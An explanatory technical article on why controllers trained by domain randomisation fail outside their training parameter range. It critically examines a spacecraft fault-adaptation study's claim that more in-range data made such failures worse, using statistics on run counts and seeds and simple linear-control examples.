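# How learned controllers fail outside the parameter range they were trained on, and whether more data from inside that range makes it worse

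## What it means to train a controller over a range of parameters

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a walking robot, the measurements are joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the body, and the commands specify where each motor should move next. Engineers traditionally derive controllers by hand from equations of motion. A learned controller is instead a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network issues commands, the result receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the sum of rewards, called the return. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

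Most of this training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move. Its parameters are the numbers it needs to do this, such as the mass of each limb, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. Nobody knows their real values exactly, and the values change when a machine wears or picks up a load. Engineers therefore often train a controller over a range of values, called the training envelope, instead of on a single best guess. That leaves open what happens when the real value lies outside the envelope, and whether more training data from inside it would help. Shojaei (2026) reported in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* that, for one spacecraft controller, four times more such data made performance outside the envelope worse.

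### Why engineers randomise the simulator

Simulated robots cost little, do not break, and can run by the thousands in parallel. Real robots that cannot yet walk fall and damage themselves, so collecting even three to five minutes of real walking data may be infeasible, as Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RMA*. But every simulator is an approximation. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's returns in simulation and in reality. Engineers cannot eliminate the reality gap, but a policy that tolerates it will still transfer.

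Ordinary training, however, tends to exploit any simulator flaw that allows a higher return, such as a contact model that lets a foot push off harder than any real foot could. Muratore, Gienger and Peters call this a "virtual" improvement in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. The return rises in simulation, but the real machine performs no better or gets damaged.

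Domain randomisation repeatedly draws the simulator's parameters at random from a chosen distribution during training, so that a trick that works for only one set of values stops helping the controller. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides the technique into visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomisation, which varies physical properties such as masses, joint friction and contact forces. Failures outside a range of physical parameters fall under dynamics randomisation.

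*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of training over a range of parameters. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each simulated episode of about four seconds, the program drew new values for 95 parameters from set ranges. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter of its default to four times it, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times the default, and the puck's mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one weighed about 0.2 kg). A policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten trials on the real arm. The best policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, although little effort had gone into matching the simulator to the arm.

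### The objective, and what it leaves out

Write $\mu$ for one complete set of parameter values and $\rho(\mu)$ for the distribution that generates them. Peng and colleagues train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, \mu)\big], \qquad J(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} \,\big|\, \pi, \mu\big].$$

The term $J(\pi, \mu)$ is the expected return with the parameters held at $\mu$, meaning the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over $T$ steps, averaged over repeated runs. $J(\pi)$ is the average of $J(\pi, \mu)$ over values of $\mu$ drawn from $\rho$. The training envelope is the set of values that $\rho$ can produce. Values outside it have zero weight, so a policy's performance there doesn't affect $J(\pi)$. For example, if the draws stop at a payload of 6 kg, two policies that behave alike up to 6 kg have the same score, even if one can carry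 7 kg and the other fails.

Domain randomisation also optimises average performance over the training range, so a policy can score well and still fail on rarely sampled combinations of parameters within that range. Classical robust control, as Muratore and colleagues note, guards against the worst case within stated bounds.

The usual justification therefore depends on what the randomisation covers. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) states that the policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the randomisation covers that environment's true dynamics. Even then, the policy may perform poorly there, because a good average over the range can hide poor results at particular parameter values. If the randomisation does not cover the true dynamics, the training objective does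 not measure performance in the target environment at all.

### Three ways to be outside

In the simplest case, one parameter lies outside its training range, and some experiments test this deliberately. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained on simulated bodies with mass and damping scaled to 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested at 1.0 and 2.0. Jeen calls the first test interpolation and the second extrapolation. Training used neither value, but 1.0 lies between the two training values and 2.0 lies above both.

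Kumar and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in simulation over ranges slightly wider than those used in training:

| Parameter | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Position gain of the motor controller | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |
| Damping gain of the motor controller | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Payload (kg) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 |
| Centre of mass (cm) | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
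| Motor strength | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |

Each extension looks small, but they add up. If the test program draws one value per row, uniformly and independently, only about one test setting in ten falls inside the training range on all six rows. With many parameters, widening each range slightly puts nearly every test case outside the training range on at least one parameter, even if only barely.

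**The combination never occurs in training.** Each value can be within its own range while the set as a whole is new. Muratore and colleagues give a toy example in which someone lands at random on Mars or Venus and is about to be launched from a catapult. The launch depends on gravity, the stiffness of the spring and how far the spring is already stretched. The program draws either all three Martian values or all three Venusian ones, so training never includes a Martian catapult under Venusian gravity, even though it uses each of those values.

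Independent draws avoid this in principle, since any combination can occur, but in practice they cannot fill a large space. Peng and colleagues trained each policy on about 100 million samples in episodes of 100 steps, so each policy saw at most a million parameter draws. Splitting each of 95 ranges into a lower and an upper half gives about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations, almost all of which are inside the envelope but absent from the data. Danesh and colleagues' formal definition allows for this by counting a target as in-distribution only where the density of the collected samples stays close to the density the designer intended.

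**The kind of change was never randomised.** Some discrepancies between the simulator and the real robot have no parameter to randomise, so widening the range of another parameter, such as friction, does not add them to the training data. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish these omitted effects from wrong parameter values and list many of them. Limbs that the simulator treats as rigid bend under load, gears wear, and motors behave differently when hot. A battery's voltage drops when the robot accelerates hard, by an amount that depends on the battery's temperature and age, and this reduces the available torque.

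To measure the effect of this kind of omission, Peng and colleagues retrained the puck policy several times, each time leaving out one source of variation, and tested the resulting policies on the real arm. Success fell from 89% to 64% with arm masses held fixed, to 48% with puck friction fixed, to 29% with a fixed interval between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. Each figure is based on 12 to 28 trials, so the ranking is rough, but the two largest drops are far too big to be due to chance. Those two came from leaving out timing variation and sensor noise, which a designer thinking about masses and friction might easily overlook.

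An unmodelled change is not always harmful. The same team taped a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which no simulation had included, and the full policy still succeeded 91% of the time. This is plausibly because the packet mostly lowered friction, and training had already covered a fifty-fold range of friction. Kumar and colleagues' robot succeeded in 70% of its trials on a flight of hiking-trail stairs, although its training terrain had no stairs. Success seems to depend on whether the new effect acts on the machine in a similar way to something that was varied in training.

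### Robust policies and adaptive policies

One way for a policy to handle a range of parameters is to be robust, which means using one fixed rule across the whole range. Given the same joint angles and speeds, a robust policy issues the same command whether the robot carries nothing or 6 kg. Such a rule has to be a compromise, and Kumar and colleagues observe that it tends to be over-conservative.

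An adaptive policy estimates the current parameters from its recent history and acts accordingly. It can do this because the parameters affect how the robot responds to commands. For example, the same command moves a joint less when the load is heavier. Peng and colleagues gave their best policy a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of past states and actions. On the real arm it reached the 89% already mentioned, against 67% for a randomised policy with no memory. In simulation the two were closer, at 91% and 83%.

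Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method of Kumar and colleagues and also the one in Shojaei's spacecraft, splits the job into two training phases.

In the first phase, the policy is trained with information that no real robot could have, the simulator's true parameters. A small network, the encoder, receives them as 17 numbers: three for the mass and position of the payload, twelve for the strengths of the individual motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain underfoot. The encoder compresses these into a code of eight numbers. The policy receives the code, the robot's current state and its previous action, and outputs a target position for each of the twelve joints. Reinforcement learning trains the policy and encoder together, so the code comes to contain the information about the parameters that is useful for choosing actions. Different parameter settings that require the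 same behaviour can therefore have the same code.

A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers. The second phase therefore trains another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second of movement. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which the simulator supplies the true code $z$ and training reduces the squared error $\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2$ of the module's estimate $\hat z$.

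In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues let the robot walk on the module's estimates, including bad ones, and pair the resulting histories with the correct codes. If the histories came from a policy that used the true code, they would show only smooth walking, and the module would have no practice with the stumbles that its own errors cause. After training, the module updates its estimate ten times a second on the real robot, while the policy issues commands a hundred times a second. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (2023) describes the same two phases outside legged locomotion, for parameters such as mass, drag and outside disturbances.

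On the slightly widened test ranges in the table, the adaptive robot completed 73.5% of simulated episodes and a fixed robust policy completed 62.4%. A version that received the true code completed 76.2%, so estimating the code from history lowered the rate by less than three points. A variant that tried to estimate the 17 physical numbers themselves completed only 56.5%, which supports using a compressed code.

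Adaptation does not remove the limits of the training range. The policy learned to respond to codes, and the adaptation module learned to estimate them, only for parameters that the training program drew. For a parameter outside the range, both networks have to extrapolate. The module may output the wrong code, and the policy may respond badly to an unfamiliar one. Supplying the true code removes only the first problem. Kumar and colleagues write that the situations in training should encompass what the robot will meet in the real world.

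### Two meanings of "more data"

People use "more data" to mean either more breadth or more volume, which affect the objective differently. Breadth is how wide the envelope is and how many parameters it covers. Volume is how much training data comes from a fixed envelope.

Widening the range changes $\rho$ by giving weight to parameter values that had none, so the optimiser starts to favour policies that handle them. However, one policy must then serve more conditions. Danesh and colleagues say there is no clear guidance on how to design the randomisation. Their method widens it in steps, checking after each one whether a set of value estimates still differ on a small sample of data from the target. Other methods use real measurements to adjust the distribution during training. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026),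 these tend to give better policies on the target machine than randomisation with no real data.

Increasing the volume of training data does not change $\rho$. The training program can increase the volume by drawing more distinct parameter sets or by running the policy for longer on each set, and the total number of simulated steps does not show which it did. Kumar and colleagues trained their policy on 1.2 billion simulated steps and redrew the parameters with a probability of 0.004 at each step, or once every 250 steps on average, which gives about 4.8 million redraws. Had they drawn parameters only at the start of each episode, which lasts up to 1,000 steps, the same number of steps could have contained as few as 1.2 million parameter sets.

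Muratore and colleagues work out what the number of distinct draws does. No program can compute the average over all of $\rho$, so training maximises an estimate from $n$ parameter sets:

$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \mu_i).$$

Here $J(\pi, \mu_i)$ is the expected return under the $i$-th set. The policy that maximises this estimate overfits slightly to the sampled sets. Its score on them is on average higher than the best score attainable over the whole distribution, and Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected excess cannot grow as $n$ increases. In the catapult example, where the aim is to keep the flight low, the excess is still about 0.9 metres of height after 30 draws.

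Longer runs on the same sets reduce the noise that random starting positions and sensor errors add to each $J(\pi, \mu_i)$, but they leave $n$ unchanged. A fourfold increase in data could therefore mean a better sample of the envelope or a closer fit to the existing sample.

In both cases the objective stays the same. With enough draws, $\hat J_n$ converges to $J$, which covers only parameters inside the envelope. A held-out test set from the same distribution also covers only the envelope, as does an error bound derived from such a set by split-conformal calibration. More data from inside the envelope can bring the policy closer to the best one for that range. As it does, the policy's behaviour outside the envelope may improve, stay the same or get worse, and the objective gives no reason to expect one of these over the others.

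## The spacecraft experiment in which more data made the controller worse

The spacecraft controller that Shojaei retrained on extra data is part of AMPLE-GNC, an experimental software system for deep-space missions. GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control, which cover planning a spacecraft's path, working out its position and orientation, and commanding the devices that move it.

AMPLE-GNC has three tiers. A language model with 360 million parameters translates an operator's instruction into a formal plan, a verifier checks the plan against constraints, and a fault-adaptive controller handles actuator faults in flight. A separate program, the runtime shield, limits all three and can put the spacecraft into a safe hold. Shojaei tested the system in Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator, on a craft that can move along and rotate about three axes. Mirji and Ahmadi also used Basilisk and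 domain randomisation to train a controller that recovers a satellite's orientation after unknown failures.

The finding about data volume concerns only the fault-adaptive controller. It uses Rapid Motor Adaptation to infer, from the craft's recent behaviour, what has gone wrong with an actuator, such as a thruster or a reaction wheel (a motor-driven flywheel that turns the craft by changing speed). The usual way to describe such a fault is with a gain $g$ that multiplies the command $u$:

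$$u_{\text{applied}} = g\,u.$$

A healthy actuator has $g = 1$. A sign fault makes $g$ negative, so the actuator pushes the wrong way. A continuous-gain fault changes the strength of the push. At $g = 0.6$, for example, the actuator delivers 60% of the commanded torque.

The abstract contains these scores, each the share of faults from which the controller recovered:

| Controller | Faults tested | Sign faults | Gain faults |
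|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-adaptive controller | Inside the envelope | 97.8% | 94.4% |
| Best classical adaptive controller | Inside the envelope | No figure | 55% |
| PD controller with no knowledge of faults | Inside the envelope | 0%, fault type not specified | 0%, fault type not specified |
| End-to-end reinforcement learning | Inside the envelope | 0%, fault type not specified | 0%, fault type not specified |
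| "Split-conformant" retrain | Outside the envelope | 57–67%, fault type not specified | 57–67%, fault type not specified |
| Retrain with four times more data | Outside the envelope | Lower, no figure | Lower, no figure |

The abstract does not give the limits of the envelope, the fault values tested outside it, the number of runs or training seeds, or the definition of recovery. It also does not report how far the score fell when Shojaei added data.

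### Reading the scores inside the envelope

The comparison with PD control looks dramatic, but part of it follows from the equations. A PD controller (proportional-derivative) commands a torque that depends on the pointing error $\theta$ and on how fast that error is changing: $u = -k_p\theta - k_d\dot\theta$, with $k_p$ and $k_d$ positive. For rotation about one axis, with moment of inertia $I$, a faulty actuator gives

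$$I\,\ddot\theta = -g\,(k_p\theta + k_d\dot\theta).$$

If $g$ is negative, the torque pushes the craft away from its target and the error grows exponentially, so a PD controller should score close to 0% on sign faults. If $g$ is positive, the error still shrinks to zero, but more slowly. With common tunings, recovery takes about four times as long at a quarter of the normal gain. A score of 0% on gain faults would therefore need another cause, such as a short time limit, a limit on torque, or a range of gains that extends below zero.

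This is one reason the definition of recovery matters. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) defines success for a simulated floating robot as staying within 5 cm of a goal for at least 50 consecutive steps. A spacecraft study could set a comparable limit on pointing error and a deadline for reaching it. A slow controller that would fail under a short deadline could pass under a longer one. The shield could also affect the scores. Shojaei found that a latching shield, which stays in safe hold once it triggers, can suppress a controller capable of recovering. The abstract does not specify whether the shield was active during the recovery tests.

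The 0% for end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a single network from scratch to turn measurements into commands, also depends on how Shojaei trained that baseline. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez show that the training method can make a large difference. Their robot has eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, and up to four thrusters can lose some or all of their thrust or jam open. With four failures at once, their best end-to-end policy succeeded in 70.2% of episodes without any sensor for the faults. During training, its critic, a second network that estimates future reward to guide the policy's updates, received the true fault state. The robot does not need the critic after training. Recurrent policies, which have memory, reached at most 4.0% when trained without the fault information, while a policy without memory reached 66.4% when its critic received it.

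In that comparison, the paper treats the basic policy's score of 4.8% as evidence about training with failures, even though it describes that policy as trained without them. The 70.2% still shows that end-to-end training can cope with serious actuator faults, at least on this robot, so Shojaei's 0% may reflect a weak baseline more than a limit of the approach.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated tasks built around sign faults, in which an actuator reverses direction. A policy with no memory and no information about the fault cannot tell a normal actuator from a reversed one. A command that helps in one case does harm in the other, and a compromise tends to do badly in both. If Shojaei's end-to-end baseline had no memory, more training data would not have removed this conflict.

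The classical adaptive controller is a more informative comparison. It adjusts its settings in flight by a rule that engineers derive from the equations of motion. The learned controller recovered from 94.4% of gain faults, compared with 55% for the classical one. But a classical controller has no training envelope, so there is no obvious reason for its score to drop outside the learned controller's envelope. The abstract doesn't give the classical controller's score there, but if it still recovered from about 55% of faults, the retrained controller's 57–67% would be only slightly better.

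Shojaei also added noise to the star tracker, a camera that works out the craft's orientation from the stars, and performance stayed flat up to a noise level of 0.005. This tested the controller with worse measurements, so it does not show how the controller copes with faults beyond its training range.

### What "outside" could mean for an actuator fault

A sign has only two values, so if training included both, no sign fault on a single actuator can lie outside the training envelope. The tests outside it must then have used new gains or new combinations, such as reversed actuators on two axes when training had reversed only one at a time. Three axes with two signs each give eight combinations, and training could leave some of them out.

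These tests differ in difficulty, and spacecraft researchers do not all use the same terms for them. *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) covers a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels, each of which can lose some of its effectiveness. The paper reports accurate estimates of 25 "out-of-distribution" faults, with a mean error of 0.0073. Those faults were missing from a discrete training library, but every wheel's effectiveness still lay between 0 and 1. The test therefore resembles Jeen's interpolation test and does not show what would happen at a gain of 1.3 or −0.5.

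A low score outside the training range can also reflect the machine's physical limits. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained a comparison policy that received the true state of every thruster at every step. With four failures it succeeded in 82.4% of episodes, and in 80.1% when all four failed thrusters were dead. Since this policy knew the faults exactly, some of its failures may have been in episodes that no controller could have completed. If Shojaei's outer test values included actuators much weaker than those in training, physical limits may also explain part of that shortfall. Testing a controller that receives the true fault, as Kumar and colleagues did with their walking robot, would help to distinguish extrapolation failure from a harder task.

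The mix of faults in a test set can also change a policy's average success rate substantially. With four faulty thrusters, the best policy that Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained succeeded in 96.2% of episodes when the thrusters had lost part of their thrust, but in 52.2% when they produced none. Shojaei's 57–67% could be a range over fault types, gain values or training seeds.

### The meaning of "split-conformant"

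The abstract uses the word "split-conformant" once, without defining it. It looks like "split-conformal", which Shojaei uses in the same abstract for a separate certificate on recovery deadlines. But split-conformal calibration sets an error bound and does not retrain a controller, and nothing in the abstract indicates that Shojaei used it to measure the drop in performance.

A more plausible reading is that Shojaei kept the training and test faults strictly separate when retraining the controller, so that no fault in the test had appeared in training. The language model's evaluation offers some support for this. Shojaei used a "de-leaked" test, which suggests a test cleared of material that overlapped with training, and probably worried about leakage for the controller too, though this is an inference.

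The 97.8% and 94.4% scores apparently belong to the original controller, and the 57–67% to a second, retrained one. Extrapolation failure means a loss relative to the same controller's performance inside the envelope, and the abstract does not give the retrained controller's score there. If that score differs from the original's, the gap of 27 points or more on gain faults does not measure extrapolation failure. The abstract also gives no score for the original controller outside the envelope, so the effect of retraining is unknown too.

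### How large a drop would need to be

Without run counts, nobody can compute exact confidence intervals, but the percentages imply a minimum number of runs. If each score is the share of successes in a single set of runs, 97.8% requires at least 45 runs (44 successes) and 94.4% at least 18 (17 successes). If Shojaei used the same number of runs for both, that number was at least 89. Many larger numbers also fit, such as 180 (176 and 170 successes) and 500 (489 and 472).

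With 90 runs per fault type, the 95% confidence interval would be about 92–99% for sign faults and 88–98% for gain faults. The controller's advantage over the best classical baseline would be far too large to be due to chance, but the small difference between its scores on the two fault types could be.

The effect of extra data is harder to establish. When two controllers each have $n$ independent test runs and true success rates near $p$, chance alone will usually keep the difference between their scores below

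$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table below applies this to a score of 62%, the middle of the reported range. The last run count is the number of episodes Castan and Olivarez-Mendez used per condition, and the others are illustrative.

| Runs per controller | 95% interval for a score of 62% | Drop needed to stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 52–71% | 14 points |
| 180 | 55–69% | 10 points |
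| 500 | 58–66% | 6 points |
| 5,120 | 61–63% | 2 points |

With only 90 test runs, noise could explain the whole spread from 57% to 67%, or a fall from 62% to 50%. With 5,120 runs, even a three-point fall would be hard to explain by random variation among the test runs alone.

Those margins cover only the luck of the test. Training adds its own, because a seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of the random draws, and two runs with identical settings produce different controllers. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and each data volume has $m$ seeds with $n$ test runs each, the standard deviation of the difference is

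$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}.$$

More test runs shrink only the second term. If $\sigma$ were five points, the drop would have to exceed about 14 points with one seed per data volume, even after an unlimited number of tests. Five seeds per volume would lower that threshold to about six points.

Seeds have affected results in comparable work. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez trained with three seeds, and with one thruster stuck fully open, a single outlying seed raised the mean final error to 0.107 cm while the median stayed below 0.08 cm. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an automated system for developing spacecraft controllers that measures how much results on a given problem vary between seeds and accepts an improvement only if it stands out from that variation. The same check would be useful for a reported drop in performance.

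### What may have changed along with the data

Even if the drop is real and repeats across seeds, the extra data might not be its cause, because it is difficult to quadruple a training set without changing anything else.

Training length is the most obvious complication. If the program makes a fixed number of passes through the data, four times as much data means four times as many updates to the network. A drop in performance could then come from overtraining, and the same drop might appear if the program trained for longer on the original data. If the program makes a fixed number of updates instead, the network sees each example a quarter as often and may fit the larger set less well.

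Rapid Motor Adaptation also makes the cause harder to identify because it trains two networks in separate phases. The extra data could have gone to the policy, to the adaptation module that estimates the fault, or to both. If it went only to the module, the policy stayed the same, so any deterioration must have come from the module's estimates, and an engineer would work on the module. If the policy changed too, either network could have caused the deterioration.

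The added data may also have changed the distribution. Shojaei describes it as "in-regime", which most naturally means it came from inside the envelope. But suppose that half of the original faults were mild and half severe, and that the extra data quadrupled the number of mild faults and added no severe ones. Mild faults would then make up 80% of the set. The envelope would have the same limits, but training would give much less weight to the severe faults near its edge. That change in weighting, apart from the increase in volume, could harm performance just beyond the edge.

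The result could also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the network, Shojaei tested. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, lists information leakage, confounding changes and chance as alternative explanations whenever one policy outperforms another. It also warns that repeatedly choosing checkpoints by their test scores introduces bias, and cites earlier evidence that the stopping rule affects performance. If Shojaei picked the 57–67% controller because it scored best outside the envelope, and then trained the larger-data version without a similar search, the second score would tend to be lower even if data volume had no effect.

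Network size could matter too, if it changed between the runs. The abstract does not report which of these settings stayed fixed.

### Whether breadth was the cause

Shojaei concludes that the breadth of randomisation drives generalisation and the volume of data does not. Testing that requires varying both:

| | Original data volume | Four times the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Original envelope | 57–67% | Lower, no figure |
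| Wider envelope | No figure | No figure |

This assumes that the retrained controller kept the original envelope, which the abstract does not confirm. If it did, the abstract reports results for the top row only, and these are relevant to the claim about volume, subject to the doubts above. A claim about breadth needs at least one score from the bottom row, measured on the same test faults, and those faults must remain outside the wider envelope. If they fell inside it, the experiment would only show that a controller handles faults better when it has trained on them, which is useful to an engineer but is not evidence of extrapolation.

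If the controller was retrained on a wider range of parameters, then Shojaei did vary the breadth of the training data. But the abstract doesn't give the original controller's score outside its training range, so we can't measure the benefit.

The abstract also includes a result closer to a test of breadth, though for the language model rather than the controller. When Shojaei fine-tuned the language model again on more varied phrasings, the share of newly worded instructions it translated exactly rose from 38% to 48%. That fits the idea that variety helps, but the retraining may have added examples as well as variety, and a language model handling new wording has little in common with a controller handling a new gain.

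Ruling out data volume would not establish breadth as the explanation, because there are several other candidates. Benad and colleagues trained controllers on 20 sampled settings per task and tested them on others, with ten seeds in most cases. Their method infers the current setting from recent history and uses it to alter some of the controller's internal weights. On held-out tasks, it outperformed domain randomisation by 58.1% on average. It also outperformed a controller that received the true setting as an ordinary input, by 11.5%. The training settings were no broader, so the gains came from how the controllers obtained and used information about the settings. For faults that reverse an actuator, this may matter more than the breadth or volume of the training data.

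Widening the training range does not always help either. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that performance on changed simulated dynamics did not rise steadily as the range widened, and that in one task, training on a narrow range gave good performance on test settings outside it.

Shojaei's result is therefore best read as a report that more data failed to fix extrapolation in one system and may have made it worse. The failure is easy to believe, because the training objective gives no weight to faults outside the training range. The claim that more data made extrapolation worse depends on a drop in performance that the paper does not state. Broader training data may still be what drives generalisation, but these figures do not establish that.

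The result also calls for some caution because it comes from a single-author preprint, which Shojaei first posted on 24 June 2026. The preprint covers one simulated spacecraft, and there appears to be no published replication or reply as of early October 2026. The studies of reaction-wheel and thruster faults mentioned above are not substitutes for a replication, because neither compares different amounts of data from a fixed envelope. A direct replication could be fairly easy, since the experiment runs entirely in simulation. It would train controllers on narrow and wide envelopes at both data volumes, with several seeds for each and the same number of network updates throughout, and test them on faults outside both envelopes.

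## Why good performance inside the range says little about performance outside

A policy's behaviour outside the training range is a by-product of training inside it. That behaviour can be good or bad, and it can change with the amount of data. A machine with one unknown parameter is enough to show this.

### Illustration: an actuator of unknown strength

The example is an illustration and does not model any particular machine. Let $x(t)$ be the error at step $t$, $u(t)$ the command and $b$ the strength of the actuator. The controller multiplies the error by a fixed gain $k$:

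$$x(t+1) = x(t) + b\,u(t), \qquad u(t) = -k\,x(t).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x(t+1) = (1 - bk)\,x(t)$, so each step multiplies the error by $1 - bk$. The error shrinks toward zero if $0 < bk < 2$. If $bk > 2$, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the error changes sign at every step and grows.

Suppose training draws $b$ uniformly from $[0.5, 1.5]$ and picks the gain $k$ that minimises the mean of $(1-bk)^2$. The mean of $b$ is 1 and the mean of $b^2$ is 1.0833, so the objective is $1 - 2k + 1.0833k^2$, which is smallest at $k = 1/1.0833 = 0.923$. The loop is then unstable once $b$ exceeds $2/k = 2.17$, but the training objective does not include this limit.

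| Actuator strength $b$ | Position | Error left after one step | Error left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lower edge of the envelope | 54% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | Centre | 8% | Below 0.001% |
| 1.5 | Upper edge | −38% | 0.007% |
| 2.0 | Outside | −85% | 19% |
| 2.1 | Outside | −94% | 53% |
| 2.2 | Outside | −103% | 135% |
| 2.3 | Outside | −112% | 319% |

The error left after one step changes steadily with $b$, with no break at the edge of the envelope or at the limit, but a success score can still drop suddenly. If passing means bringing the error below 5% within ten steps, the controller passes at every $b$ inside the envelope and up to 1.89, and fails above that. A controller with $k = 1.1$ also passes everywhere inside the envelope, but it fails above 1.58. Both would score 100% in a test confined to the envelope, so that score cannot show how far outside the envelope each one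 starts to fail.

Widening the training range to $[0.5, 2.5]$ lowers the gain to 0.581 and raises the stability limit to 3.44, but it slows correction in the middle of the old range. At $b = 1$, the error left after one step rises from 0.08 to 0.42 of its starting value, because the same gain now has to work for much stronger actuators too.

### Why a reversed actuator needs more than a wider range

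If $b$ is negative, any positive $k$ makes the factor $1 - bk$ greater than 1, so the error grows from the first step. A negative $k$ would work for negative $b$ but make the error grow for positive $b$. Adding reversed actuators to the training range does not help a fixed gain either. If $b$ is equally likely to lie in $[-1.5, -0.5]$ or $[0.5, 1.5]$, its mean is zero, so the gain that minimises the mean squared error is $k = 0$, and the controller does nothing.

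The controller therefore has to identify the sign of $b$. Without noise this takes one step, since $b = (x(t+1) - x(t))/u(t)$. A minimal adaptive policy computes $b$ this way and then applies the command $u = -x/b$, which removes the whole error.

Mathematicians have studied the need for memory in the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), where the machine follows linear equations and the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. No fixed gain on the current state stabilises both systems, but they are both stabilised by the command $u(t) = -0.21\,x(t-1)$, which uses only the previous state.

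That example reverses the machine's own motion and leaves the actuator alone. A reversed actuator is harder. Suppose the command is a weighted sum of the last $H$ states, with fixed weights $K_0, \dots, K_{H-1}$. For the illustrative plant, stability depends on the roots of

$$p(z) = z^H - z^{H-1} - b\,(K_0 z^{H-1} + K_1 z^{H-2} + \dots + K_{H-1}).$$

All roots of $p(z)$ must lie inside the unit circle. Since $p(z)$ is positive for large $z$, this requires $p(1) > 0$. But $p(1) = -b\,(K_0 + \dots + K_{H-1})$, which changes sign when $b$ does, so no choice of weights works for both $b$ and $-b$. A controller that handles both must use its memory nonlinearly, for example by dividing by an estimate of $b$.

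Some of the theory excludes this case by assumption. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) assumes that at least one gain stabilises every system in the training distribution. For the illustrative plant, no such gain exists if the range of $b$ contains both signs.

### How more draws can make the controller worse

So far the gain has depended only on the range. It can also depend on the number of draws if training includes a penalty that does not grow with the data. Engineers add such penalties to keep a network's weights small, for example. With $N$ draws $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and a penalty of 2 on $k^2$, training minimises

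$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - b_i k)^2 + 2k^2.$$

Replacing the sums by their expected values gives

$$k = \frac{N}{1.0833N + 2}, \qquad \text{and a stability limit of } \frac{2}{k} = 2.167 + \frac{4}{N}.$$

| Draws $N$ | Gain $k$ | Mean squared error inside the envelope | Stable up to $b$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.632 | 0.169 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 0.828 | 0.087 | 2.42 |
| 64 | 0.897 | 0.078 | 2.23 |
| 256 | 0.916 | 0.077 | 2.18 |

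At $b = 2.3$ the loop is stable with 16 draws and unstable with 64, although performance inside the envelope improves with each row of the table. With little data, the penalty keeps the gain low, which happens to protect the loop against strong actuators. More data outweighs the penalty, so the gain rises and the loop loses this protection.

Actual draws scatter around their expected values, so the change is less sharp than the table suggests. Under a normal approximation, roughly four in five controllers trained on 16 draws would be stable at $b = 2.3$, compared with about one in seven trained on 64. An experimenter who trained many controllers at each data volume would see the success rate fall, but could easily miss the change by training only one at each.

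If the penalty grows in proportion to $N$, the effect disappears. With a penalty of $N/8$, which equals 2 at $N = 16$, the gain is 0.828 at every data volume. More draws then only reduce the scatter, which helps slightly at $b = 2.3$. The usual LQR cost behaves this way. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes the penalty on commands in the cost of each sampled system, so the penalty keeps its weight however many systems the program draws.

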